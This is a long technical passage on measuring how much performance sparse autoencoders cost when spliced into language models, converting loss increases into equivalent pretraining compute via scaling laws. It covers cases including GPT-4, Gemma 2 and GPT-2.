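The loss recovered narrows this range, given some assumptions. At 98.2%, the SAE raised the loss by 1.8% as much as zero ablation did. GPT-4's tokenizer has about 100,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 11.5 nats. Suppose that zero ablation reduces GPT-4 to uniform guessing, as it very nearly did for Gemma 2 2B, and that the intact loss is between 1.5 and 3 nats. Then the SAE raised the loss by 0.15 to 0.18 nats. The first assumption is the weaker one, because an ablated model that is confidently wrong can do worse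 than uniform guessing, which would make the increase larger.

An appendix plot of loss increases for GPT-4 SAEs with 128 active latents allows a rough check. Its axis is labelled from 0.4 to 1 nat. Based on their reconstruction errors and the team's formula, the TopK SAEs on this plot had roughly 2,000 to 30,000 latents. A dictionary with 16 million latents should do a good deal better, so an increase of 0.15 to 0.18 nats is plausible. The team says it is less confident about these runs than about the corresponding GPT-2 runs.

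If the tenfold cut in compute did raise GPT-4's loss by about 0.17 nats, an increase of 0.4 nats would be equivalent to cutting its compute to about 1%, with any of the three exponents. So going from tens of thousands of latents to 16 million may have raised the equivalent compute from around 1% to 10%, but the paper reports the compute figure for only one SAE.

Testing on 64-token texts could also have affected the figure. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct later tokens less accurately than earlier ones, perhaps because more features are present by then. They also worried that 64 tokens might be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. On longer texts the loss increase would probably be larger and the percentage recovered lower. An effect seen in GPT-2 small works in the opposite direction. Splicing does the most damage there at the first position of a text, which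 makes up one token in 64 in this test but a much smaller share of a long document.

The choice of layer also matters. When the team spliced SAEs into GPT-2 small, the loss rose more at later layers. If GPT-4 is similar, an SAE halfway through the network would have had a higher compute figure than one five sixths of the way through.

### Billions or trillions of features

Directly after the compute comparison, OpenAI writes that fully mapping the concepts in frontier models may require "billions or trillions of features". Neither the announcement nor the paper includes a calculation of these numbers from the 10% figure. The reasoning appears to be that large models represent a huge number of concepts, 16 million latents evidently miss some of them, and larger dictionaries miss fewer.

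This assumes that the missing loss comes from missing latents, and the paper's own fits give some reason to doubt it. Gao and colleagues found that their formula for reconstruction error fitted much better with a constant term that extra latents do not reduce. They had expected the error to fall towards zero as dictionaries grew, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct anything. At k = 128 the constant term is about 0.18, and the formula gives an error of 0.23 for 16 million latents, 0.20 for a billion and 0.18 for a trillion.

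Those extrapolations go far beyond the fitted dictionaries, which have roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. A separate fit of error against SAE training compute has a floor of only 0.09. But if there is a floor near these values, a larger dictionary alone would not make the reconstruction nearly exact, and GPT-4's equivalent compute might stay well below 100%.

The team's tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some that are pure noise. To see how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained SAEs on random vectors with as many entries as GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for real activations and more than 30 million times as many for random vectors.

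Whether this limits the compute figure depends on what the unexplained part does. If the later layers ignore it, a dictionary could leave it out without increasing the loss. If the model uses it but it doesn't break down into a few directions per token, more latents will help only slowly. In the discussion under the paper's forum announcement, one of Gao and colleagues called this an open problem, writing that SAEs might not efficiently capture every kind of information, such as circular features. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction describes. The same author was fairly optimistic about scale. Given a trusted recipe, the engineering needed to capture all of a model's behaviour might add a year, but the author called these estimates "very low confidence and basically made up".

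Training compute is a further obstacle. The number of tokens GPT-4 SAEs needed to converge grew as roughly the 0.65 power of the number of latents. On that trend, an SAE with a billion latents needs about 15 times as many tokens as one with 16 million. Compute per token grows nearly in proportion to the number of latents, so the whole run would take about 900 times as much compute. The team notes that this trend has to break eventually, because otherwise each latent would get almost no training signal.

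### A dictionary that is too wide

A dictionary large enough to recover 100% of the loss might still explain nothing. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an SAE with infinitely many latents and k = 1, so that only one latent is active on each token. Its latents can fill the space of possible activations so densely that every activation vector has its own latent. The reconstruction is then perfect, and splicing it in doesn't change the loss.

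Both scores would be 100% and L0 would be as low as possible, but the SAE would only have assigned each activation vector its own latent. Two sentences about the same subject would activate unrelated latents, and nobody could learn anything about the model by studying them. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but widening one moves it closer. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 360 bits with 32,768 latents and about 650 bits with 16 million, not counting the coefficients. The larger SAE can therefore pass more information about each token to the later layers at the same L0. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider reconstruction error an unfair basis for comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The compute figure has the same problem because it depends on the same reconstruction.

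*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports results for a series of SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. As the dictionary grew from 768 to 12,288 latents, loss recovered against zero ablation rose from 91.5% to 97.1%, so the loss increase shrank by about two thirds. Some of the improvement came from a rise in L0 from 35 to 44. The improvement would look larger still on a compute scale, but these scores don't measure whether the extra latents correspond to anything a person would recognise.

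Gao and colleagues also ran tests that do not depend on reconstruction. In one, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text. On GPT-4, these predictions improved as the SAE trained, although it never saw the tasks, and they beat a baseline that used individual entries of the residual stream. Tests on GPT-2 small also tended to favour larger dictionaries. These results are some evidence that the large dictionary found real features, but the 10% compute figure is not. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a large fraction of the random activations they inspected, especially for GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept.

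Raising k could also inflate GPT-4's compute figure, but it would make the SAE somewhat less interpretable. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, and reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. At k = 512, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and the SAEs did worse on the classification tasks.

### Replacing latents with their explanations

Gao and colleagues also tried a test that addresses this weakness directly. It measures how much performance a model loses if one keeps only the parts that one can explain. The test has four steps, and the team ran it on SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

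1. For each latent, collect texts that activate it and find the shortest ending of each text that still does so at half strength or more. Then check which tokens in that ending could be anything. The result is a set of short patterns with wildcards, which serves as the latent's explanation. This method is called Neuron to Graph.
2. On new text, use only the patterns to predict how active each latent should be.
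3. Multiply each latent's predictions by a constant that brings them as close as possible to its true activations. If s is the prediction and a the true value, the constant is the average of s·a divided by the average of s².
4. Build the reconstruction from these simulated values, splice it into the model and measure the loss.

An explanation that is too broad does badly on this test. Suppose a latent is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and its explanation is just the word "stop". This explanation covers every true activation, so it scores well on tests that measure only recall. But the simulation also activates the latent wherever "stop" appears in other phrases, and these false activations corrupt the reconstruction. A structureless dictionary should also fail, because its latents have no short explanations that hold on new text.

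Larger dictionaries with fewer active latents did better. In the best case, the model running on simulated latents had a lower loss than a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the previous one. Gao and colleagues take this to show a nontrivial degree of explanation, but add that most of what the original SAE reconstructed remained unexplained. Beating a bigram model is a low bar for GPT-2 small, so a compute figure based on the explanations would be far below one based on the SAE's actual latents.

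The team did not convert these losses into compute or run the test on GPT-4. The patterns are also crude. They can capture "a word that follows these two words" but not "a mention of something flawed", a GPT-4 feature that OpenAI displayed. Explanations in ordinary English might do much better, but checking them for false activations was too expensive at the time. The test still comes closer than the 10% figure to measuring how much of the model a person can account for, which is what people tend to assume the 10% means.

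### "Explains 10% of GPT-4"

The 10% figure comes from one SAE at one layer of GPT-4. Smaller SAEs on GPT-4 probably scored much lower, and an SAE on a different model could score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a different slope in the reference curve. Later papers have quoted the figure more often than they have repeated the measurement. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, repeats it without naming GPT-4 or the SAE, which makes it look like a general property of the method.

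Researchers who train SAEs have mostly kept the older scores. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which evaluates OpenAI's SAE for GPT-2 small among others, reports the loss increase in nats and the loss recovered relative to zero ablation, but no compute equivalent. Readers can convert that loss increase to compute themselves, which they can't do with Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 result. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did calculate a compute equivalent, for a small model that they had decomposed entirely.

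The 10% is an amount of pretraining compute, not the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains. A model's capabilities don't grow in proportion to its compute. On the estimate above, the last 90% of GPT-4's pretraining compute lowered its loss by only about 0.17 nats, and the spliced model still predicts text nearly as well as the original by most people's standards. The 10% is also not a share of features, so it doesn't imply that ten times as many latents would reach 100%.

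"Explains" is also too strong a word for what the SAE does. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. The 10% figure measures only the first step, since the loss would be the same if nobody had looked at any latents. The SAE decomposes only one layer's activations, and it doesn't explain how GPT-4's layers compute them or turn the reconstruction into a prediction.

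A model trained on a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have learned most of what GPT-4 learned about common words and grammar, and much else, so the result does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

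## Lucius Bushnaq's estimate from the Chinchilla scaling law

Most researchers who train SAEs have no series of smaller models to compare with, so they must borrow a reference curve. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, used the Chinchilla scaling law for this in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong. He claimed that splicing one leading SAE into a model's residual stream usually makes the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

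Bushnaq's post cites OpenAI's 10% for GPT-4 as the best score he knew of, so it dates from after June 2024. He guessed that most SAEs would score between 0.01 and 0.1, or worse. He would have been surprised by a score of 0.5 unless the model was "so tiny and bad" that it had little performance to lose. But he found it hard to convert the results in most papers, so he couldn't rule out that some SAE did much better.

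Bushnaq thought many people outside the field hadn't noticed the problem, partly because nearly all SAE papers report loss on a linear scale. An SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a nat. He considered "loss recovered" the worst way to report loss, because papers don't always include the raw losses used to calculate it.

*Dmitry's Koan*, another forum post, gives a more extreme example. Someone could claim to have interpreted a large Llama model by noticing that it tracks which tokens tend to follow short runs of two or three others. This would explain almost all of the model's improvement in loss over an untrained network.

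### From the Chinchilla formula to a curve in compute

Bushnaq didn't show his working, but the formula is public. For the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts. They fitted the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

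N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The A term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the B term is the extra loss from having too few training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the constants as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

Converting a loss into compute requires the best split of each compute budget between parameters and text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it. Since C = 6ND, one can replace D with C/(6N), so that for a fixed budget the loss depends only on N. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

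α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as training it on 1% more text. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.46, and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)), or C^0.54. This is close to the study's well-known advice that both should grow at the same rate. Putting these values back into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the result is

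L(C) ≈ 1.693 + 1,075·C^(−0.155)

This has the same form as the reference curve in the invented example, with an irreducible loss of 1.693 and an exponent of 0.155.

### Bushnaq's guess in nats

On this curve, a model with a loss of 2.0 nats has a reducible loss of 0.307. Splicing in an SAE that raised the loss by 0.035 nats would be equivalent to cutting the model's pretraining compute to half. An increase of 0.13 nats would be equivalent to cutting it to a tenth, and 0.32 nats to a hundredth. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, those three SAEs have a loss recovered of 99.7%, 98.8% and 97.1%. So an SAE could have an impressive loss recovered and still fall in Bushnaq's range.

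A commenter asked how Bushnaq's claim could be compatible with reports of loss-recovered scores in the high 90s or even 100%. Someone replied that the score depends on the baseline, and gave an example in which the intact loss is 2, the spliced loss is 3 and the loss under zero ablation is 13. The loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or about 91%, but according to the reply, the model would be massively worse in terms of effective training compute.

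On the Chinchilla curve, splicing in the autoencoder raises the reducible loss from 0.307 to 1.307 nats, a factor of about 4.26. Raising this factor to the power −1/0.155 gives a compute-equivalent fraction of about 0.009%. The intact loss corresponds to a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens, and the spliced loss to one with about 225 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens.

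### Counting parameters at fixed training tokens

Bushnaq wasn't sure that compute was the right unit. He suggested that one could instead hold the number of training tokens, D, fixed and ask how many parameters a model would need to get the same loss. The Chinchilla formula also gives this number. With D fixed, the text penalty does not change, so the whole loss increase has to come from the penalty for a small model.

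For the model above, the small-model penalty is 0.140 nats. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.1 nats increases this to 0.240, which corresponds to a model with 20% of the parameters. The compute-optimal curve gives 16% for the same SAE. The two figures are close because the intact model splits its compute optimally between parameters and text, so a small cut in compute raises the loss by the same amount whether it comes from fewer parameters or less text.

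The two estimates diverge when the damage is large. With a spliced loss of 3, the parameter count falls to 0.2% of the original, about 24 times the fraction on the compute-optimal curve. That is only 33 million parameters, far too few for 800 billion training tokens, so a better split between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with much less compute. The 33-million-parameter model would also be smaller than any model in DeepMind's fit.

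The parameter version has practical advantages. Researchers know a public model's parameter count more often than how much text it was trained on, and in some model families every size was trained on the same text. But the result still depends on E, so it has the main weakness of a borrowed curve.

### Better models lose more compute

To show the problem with measuring loss on a linear scale, Bushnaq wrote that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Both increases are half a nat, but half a nat is a much larger share of the better model's reducible loss.

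On the Chinchilla curve, half a nat converts as follows:

| Intact loss | Spliced loss | Rise in reducible loss | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5.0 | 18% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 4% |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 163% | 0.2% |
| 1.8 | 2.3 | 467% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | undefined | none |

The figures for losses of 4.5 and 1.8 are extrapolations, since the formula gives losses of about 3.3 and 2.0 at the ends of the range DeepMind tested.

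The Chinchilla scaling law gives no equivalent compute for Bushnaq's own example of a good model, which has a loss of 1.5. That is below the law's irreducible loss of 1.693, which the curve approaches but never reaches. A real model could still have a loss of 1.5, because the constant 1.693 is specific to DeepMind's training text and tokenizer. A model tested on more predictable text, such as computer code, could easily have a lower loss.

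His comparison doesn't depend on this constant, however. On a curve with no irreducible loss and an exponent of 0.05, raising the loss from 4.5 to 5.0 leaves 12% of the compute and raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 leaves 0.3%, so the better model still keeps a much smaller fraction.

This is also why Bushnaq made an exception for tiny models. A weak model is on the steep part of the curve, where reducing the loss by half a nat takes little compute, so an SAE can increase the loss a lot and still score fairly well on equivalent compute.

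### How much depends on the irreducible loss

The estimate depends on the irreducible loss E even when E is below the intact loss. In the invented example, where E is 1.6, a loss increase of 0.1 gave a compute-equivalent fraction of 11%. If E were 1.0 and the exponent were still 0.1, the reducible loss would be 1.0 instead of 0.4. The SAE would then increase it by only a tenth, and the fraction would be 1.1^(−10), or 39%.

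This overstates the uncertainty, because a real refit would change the exponent too. If the refit keeps the same slope at the intact model, lowering E to 1.0 lowers the exponent to 0.04, and the fraction becomes 1.1^(−25), or 9%. The answer therefore hardly changes for a small loss increase, but for an increase of one nat, as in the thread's example, the two curves differ by a factor of about 120.

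Barkeshli and colleagues fit the same Chinchilla runs as DeepMind but obtained a higher irreducible loss, about 1.82, and higher exponents, 0.16 to 0.18. For a model with a loss of 2.0 and an SAE that adds 0.1, their constants give a compute-equivalent fraction of 6% to 9%, compared with 16% using DeepMind's. Because 2.0 is close to both estimates of the irreducible loss, raising the estimate by 0.13 cuts the reducible loss by about 40%. The higher exponents only partly offset this.

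The choice of scaling law also affects the estimate. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, by Kaplan and colleagues, more of each compute budget goes to model size than under Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song give the best model size as growing with C^0.73 under Kaplan's law and C^0.50 under Chinchilla's, where C is training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated that reaching the same loss takes 1.75 times as much compute under Kaplan's law as under Chinchilla's for models around the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models around the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

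Part of this difference cancels if one reads both the intact and the spliced loss off the same curve. For an SAE that raises a PaLM-sized model's loss to that of a GPT-2-sized one, the Chinchilla fraction would be about 2.3 times (4/1.75) the Kaplan fraction. The error can be larger if one divides a compute figure read off a curve by the compute the developer actually spent, because then nothing cancels.

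### A Gemma Scope autoencoder on the Chinchilla curve

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, includes one at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for which Neuronpedia lists an intact loss of 2.94 and a spliced loss of 3.05. Reading both losses directly off the Chinchilla curve gives a compute-equivalent fraction of 58%. If this were right, it would be evidence against Bushnaq, who doubted that anyone had reached 50% on a decent model.

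But the Chinchilla curve badly underestimates the compute used to train the intact model. On the curve, the model's loss of 2.94 corresponds to about 9×10^18 operations. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3×10^22 operations. The curve's estimate is only 0.03% of that.

For a model of that size trained on that much text, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.08 nats. Neuronpedia's figure of 2.94 is 0.86 nats higher, a gap about eight times the SAE's loss increase. The gap could come from different test text, a different tokenizer, a shorter context, or real differences between Google's training and DeepMind's older recipe. The published losses aren't enough to separate these causes.

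Adding only the loss increase to the predicted loss raises it from 2.08 to 2.19 and gives an estimate of 20%. This is better than the 58% estimate, but it assumes that the SAE would increase the loss by the same amount on the text that DeepMind used. An increase of 0.07 nats there would give 34%, and 0.15 nats would give 12%.

The difference in tokenizers adds a smaller error. Gemma's vocabulary is unusually large, so its tokens tend to be longer, and the loss increase per token is spread over more text. If its tokens were 10% longer than DeepMind's, the increase of 0.11 would correspond to 0.10 on the Chinchilla curve, and the fraction would rise from 20% to 23%.

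Google also trained Gemma 2 2B on much more text than the Chinchilla law recommends for a model of its size, so the model isn't on the compute-optimal curve. Under Bushnaq's alternative, which holds the training text fixed, the model with the SAE spliced in has the loss of a model with 35% as many parameters.

With this SAE spliced in, Gemma 2 2B probably has the loss of a model trained with between a tenth and a third of its pretraining compute. That would be better than Bushnaq guessed for most SAEs, but well below the 50% that would have surprised him. The estimate can't be more precise because the scaling curve was fitted to other models.

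### Would KL divergence avoid the problem?

A commenter asked Bushnaq about using the KL divergence instead. At each position in the text, the KL divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over every token in the vocabulary, where p is the intact model's probability for the token and q is the spliced model's.

Unlike the loss increase, the KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, including those that don't make them worse on average. Suppose that only two tokens can come next, each half of the time. The intact model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the spliced model gives them 40% and 60%. Both models have the same loss, so the loss increase is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. If the intact model's probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies in the text, the two measures would agree on average.

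KL divergence is therefore a better test of whether the SAE preserved the model's behaviour. But the reply to the commenter was that KL divergence alone would also fail to track the right scale as models become more powerful, because the same KL divergence probably means that much more internal structure has been destroyed in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits, the parts of the network that carry out particular computations, might change its predictions a lot, but if 95% of GPT-4's were destroyed, the remaining 5% could still get most of the common cases roughly right. Another participant saw no important difference between KL divergence and the loss increase for this purpose.

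They were right that changing the measure doesn't fix the scale, and the published scaling laws can't convert KL divergence into compute. One could construct a curve by measuring how far smaller models' predictions diverge from the large model's, but separately trained models can disagree for reasons unrelated to their quality. Even then, the compute figure would not measure how many circuits had survived, which was the main point of the reply about GPT-4.

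### Replies to Bushnaq

Nobody in the thread disputed that SAEs do a lot of damage by this measure, but several people questioned how much it should count.

One commenter strongly supported measuring the loss increase in effective compute and called loss recovered against zero ablation "really quite wonky". But they argued that SAE quality has a second axis, whether researchers can explain each latent by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for it to activate. In their view, progress means finding SAEs that do better on one axis without doing worse on the other.

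Bushnaq had already granted that good reconstruction isn't enough. The network's standard basis, which treats each entry of the activation vector as its own latent, reconstructs the activations perfectly. He wrote that an SAE probably also has to be much sparser than the original activations to be useful.

Another commenter agreed with the claim but objected that the right scaling curve for a model is usually quite hard to find. They used the plain loss increase instead, and thought that the field didn't know how to evaluate SAEs. The Gemma example supports their point about the curve, since changing only the method moved the answer from 20% to 58%. Publishing the intact and spliced losses alongside any compute figure would let readers redo the conversion when a better curve appears.

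The same commenter guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large drop in effective compute, and wanted researchers to judge them more by their performance on downstream tasks. This is reasonable if the goal is, for example, to find a direction that detects a particular behaviour, because a single good latent may be enough. It is less persuasive if the goal is to trace how a model reaches an answer, since the information the SAE loses may be part of the explanation.

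Someone else suggested testing models with and without an SAE on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, to see which subjects suffer most. The reply was that a little work of this kind existed, but far less than the topic deserved, and that anyone who trains an SAE should also spend some time talking to the damaged model to find out how it is worse.

Bushnaq doesn't think interpretability has to explain everything in a model. In another post on the same page, he said it was too early to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its length. He compared his understanding of GPT-4 to a 17th-century scholar's understanding of a Toyota Corolla. The scholar doesn't need a description of every plate and cable, but does need to learn how a combustion engine works. One commenter doubted that bottom-up methods could provide even this much unless they could explain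 arbitrary parts of the model very accurately. If that is right, low reconstruction scores are a problem for Bushnaq's more modest goal too.

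## Gemma 2 fine-tuned around its autoencoders: the same features, a smaller loss

The loss increase used in the conversion depends on the language model as well as the SAE. During pretraining, the layers above the SAE received only the model's own activations, never reconstructions, so some of the increase may come from how they respond to unfamiliar input. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it, which reduced the loss increase by 30% to 55%.

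### A frozen dictionary in a slightly changed model

The main experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The team spliced in one SAE, froze both the SAE and the model's original weights, and trained small additions to the weights, called low-rank adapters. A layer that multiplied its input x by a weight matrix W now computes Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices. If W is 2,000 by 2,000, a rank-64 adapter has 256,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million in W.

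The team trained A and B on 15 million tokens of ordinary text to reduce the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the spliced model's at each position. The aim was to restore the original predictions rather than to predict the text better, but the two goals nearly coincide here. For the Gemma Scope SAE discussed in the previous section, Neuronpedia lists a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and a loss increase of 0.11.

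A Gemma Scope latent is active when its input exceeds a fixed threshold. Changing the layers below the SAE could have changed how many latents are active, so Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers above it. The SAE therefore receives the same activations as before, activates the same latents with the same coefficients, and outputs the same vector. L0 and variance explained stay the same, and only the spliced loss changes.

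On a million held-out tokens, the adapters closed at least 30% of the loss gap for every combination of sparsity, dictionary size, layer and model size tested, leaving loss increases of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. They closed a larger share for SAEs with few active latents, for small dictionaries and for larger models, possibly because those SAEs started with larger gaps. Higher-rank adapters did better. The adapters had not converged after 15 million tokens, so longer training might close more of the gap.

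### The same latents at 11% and 31%

If adapters halve the loss increase in the invented example, from 0.1 to 0.05 nats, the compute-equivalent fraction rises from 11% to 31%, though no latent has changed. The table does the same for the other ends of the range, and for the Gemma Scope SAE that came out at 20% on the Chinchilla curve, assuming that the adapters would close the same share of its gap:

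| Share of the loss gap closed | Invented model | Gemma 2 2B, Chinchilla estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 31% | 42% |
| 55% | 34% | 46% |

The figure without adapters measures how well the reconstruction can replace the activations in the model that researchers set out to explain. The figure with adapters comes closer to measuring how much usable information the reconstruction contains, because the layers above a residual-stream SAE receive no other information about the text. Better-trained adapters could presumably extract more from the reconstruction, so the second figure is a lower bound on that information.

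With unlimited retraining, though, the upper layers could become a new model that takes SAE latents as input, and its loss would be no evidence about how the original worked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research usually studies a frozen model and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that splicing in an SAE already changes the model, and that the adapters bring it closer to the original.

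On 500,000 tokens, the adapted model's later-layer activations were slightly closer to the original model's than the unadapted spliced model's were. An adapter on just the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting every later layer, which suggests that adaptation makes a fairly simple correction rather than creating a new way of computing the answer. However, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

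The latents also became a little more useful. The team ran SAEBench, a set of tests of what people can do with an SAE's latents, on its own Gemma 2 2B SAE. Here it had adapted all layers, so the activations entering the SAE also changed. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent rose from 73.2% to 76.0%, and scores for removing an unwanted concept, such as gender from a classifier of professions, rose too. An automated rating of how interpretable the latents are barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830. All of these changes are far smaller than a tripling of equivalent compute would suggest.

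### Several autoencoders at once

Nobody in the discussion of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs had measured the loss with several in place together. Chen and colleagues did so on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with 131,072 latents each. Three SAEs gave a loss of 3.55 nats and seven gave 7.83. Five, at a different set of layers, gave almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. The errors evidently compound, so adding up the loss increases from single SAEs would greatly underestimate the combined increase.

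Adapters helped much more here. They brought the loss down to 2.45 nats with three SAEs, lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters, and to 2.78 with seven. On the Chinchilla curve, the drop from 3.55 to 2.45 corresponds to roughly 300 times more compute. That curve is a crude guide for a Llama model, but the difference would be large on any plausible curve. Much of the damage from stacking SAEs therefore comes from later layers and later SAEs receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

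### Training the autoencoder on the model's output

The opposite approach is to leave the model alone and train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained an end-to-end SAE while it was spliced into the frozen model. They replaced the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction with the KL divergence from the original predictions, and kept the usual sparsity penalty.

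End-to-end training can lower the loss without improving the reconstruction. Suppose an activation has two independent components. One has a variance of 10 and the later layers don't use it, while the other has a variance of 1 and they depend on it. If an SAE has room for a latent for only one of them, training it to minimise squared distance will make it represent the first, and splicing it in will ruin the predictions. End-to-end training will make it represent the second, so its reconstruction error will be ten times larger, but splicing it in will barely change the loss.

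Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents each. At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary ones. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs more latents or more text did not noticeably improve them.

The SAE may also match the output in a less welcome way, by finding vectors that lead the later layers to the right prediction through different computations. Braun and colleagues found that activations in the later layers were much further from the original ones with an end-to-end SAE than with an ordinary SAE that had about the same loss. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, whereas two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. If many unrelated dictionaries give the same predictions, a good loss is weak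 evidence that any one of them contains the variables the model uses.

To discourage such detours, the team trained a third kind of SAE, which also has to keep the activations in all later layers close to the original ones. Here are the three kinds at layer 6 with about 40 active latents per token. The last column uses the invented model's reference curve for illustration:

| SAE trained to match | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Compute-equivalent fraction |
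|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 42.8 | 0.228 | 1% |
| The model's predictions | 39.7 | 0.099 | 11% |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 0.124 | 7% |

The second SAE has the best equivalent-compute figure, but the latents this kind learns depend on the random starting point, and splicing it in moves the model's later activations further from the original. The third kind learned similar latents from different starting points, and with it the model's last-layer activations stayed about as close to the original as with the ordinary SAE. Automated ratings found its latents at least as interpretable. Most people would choose it to study the model, even with a somewhat lower equivalent-compute figure.

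Braun and colleagues considered the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They replied that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it is right to optimise for performance directly. That seems fair for the third kind of SAE, where the extra loss terms keep the model's computation close to the original, but their own results are good evidence for the objection in the case of the second kind.

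Chen and colleagues compared adapters with end-to-end SAEs by the hours each needed to reach a given loss at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 64 active latents per token, an ordinary SAE plus adapters reached 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. An ordinary SAE on its own took 59 hours to reach 2.60 and never reached 2.59. Even differences this small matter, since on the invented model, reducing the loss increase from 0.10 to 0.07 nats nearly doubles the equivalent compute. On Llama 3.2 1B, the end-to-end SAE was slower but eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 nats compared with 2.70. Neither end-to-end SAE had clearly converged after more than a week.

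Much of the compute in end-to-end training goes to running the model backwards as well as forwards. The schedule in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) avoids most of that compute by training on squared distance for 475 million tokens and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million.

### Errors of the same size that do different damage

How much a reconstruction error raises the loss depends on more than its size. In March 2024, an experiment on Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs replaced each activation with a random point exactly as far away as the SAE's reconstruction. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, measured by KL divergence, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. By these loss ratios, if an SAE leaves 11% of the invented model's compute, a random error of the same size would leave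 31% to 55%.

The gap remained when the experiment replaced the activation of a single token, so it didn't come from errors building up across the text. The gap was smaller at the outputs of attention layers and vanished for some layers.

This puzzled researchers, and for a while SAEs seemed to be making unusually harmful mistakes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair to SAEs. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. A random direction mostly falls where they vary little, and the model is less sensitive there. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones and moved the original activation along the difference between them.

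Against this baseline, SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful. At layer 6, they did about as much damage as the artificial errors for SAEs with a range of L0 values, though the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors seem to lie in directions along which the model's activations vary, as expected if the SAE is missing real information.

Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors of end-to-end SAEs. The effect on the predictions stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training seems to produce errors in directions that have little effect on the predictions, but only up to a certain length. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the latents of these SAEs to influence the predictions more than ordinary latents do, but they didn't. At an L0 of about 30, latents from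 SAEs trained only on predictions had the least influence of the three kinds.

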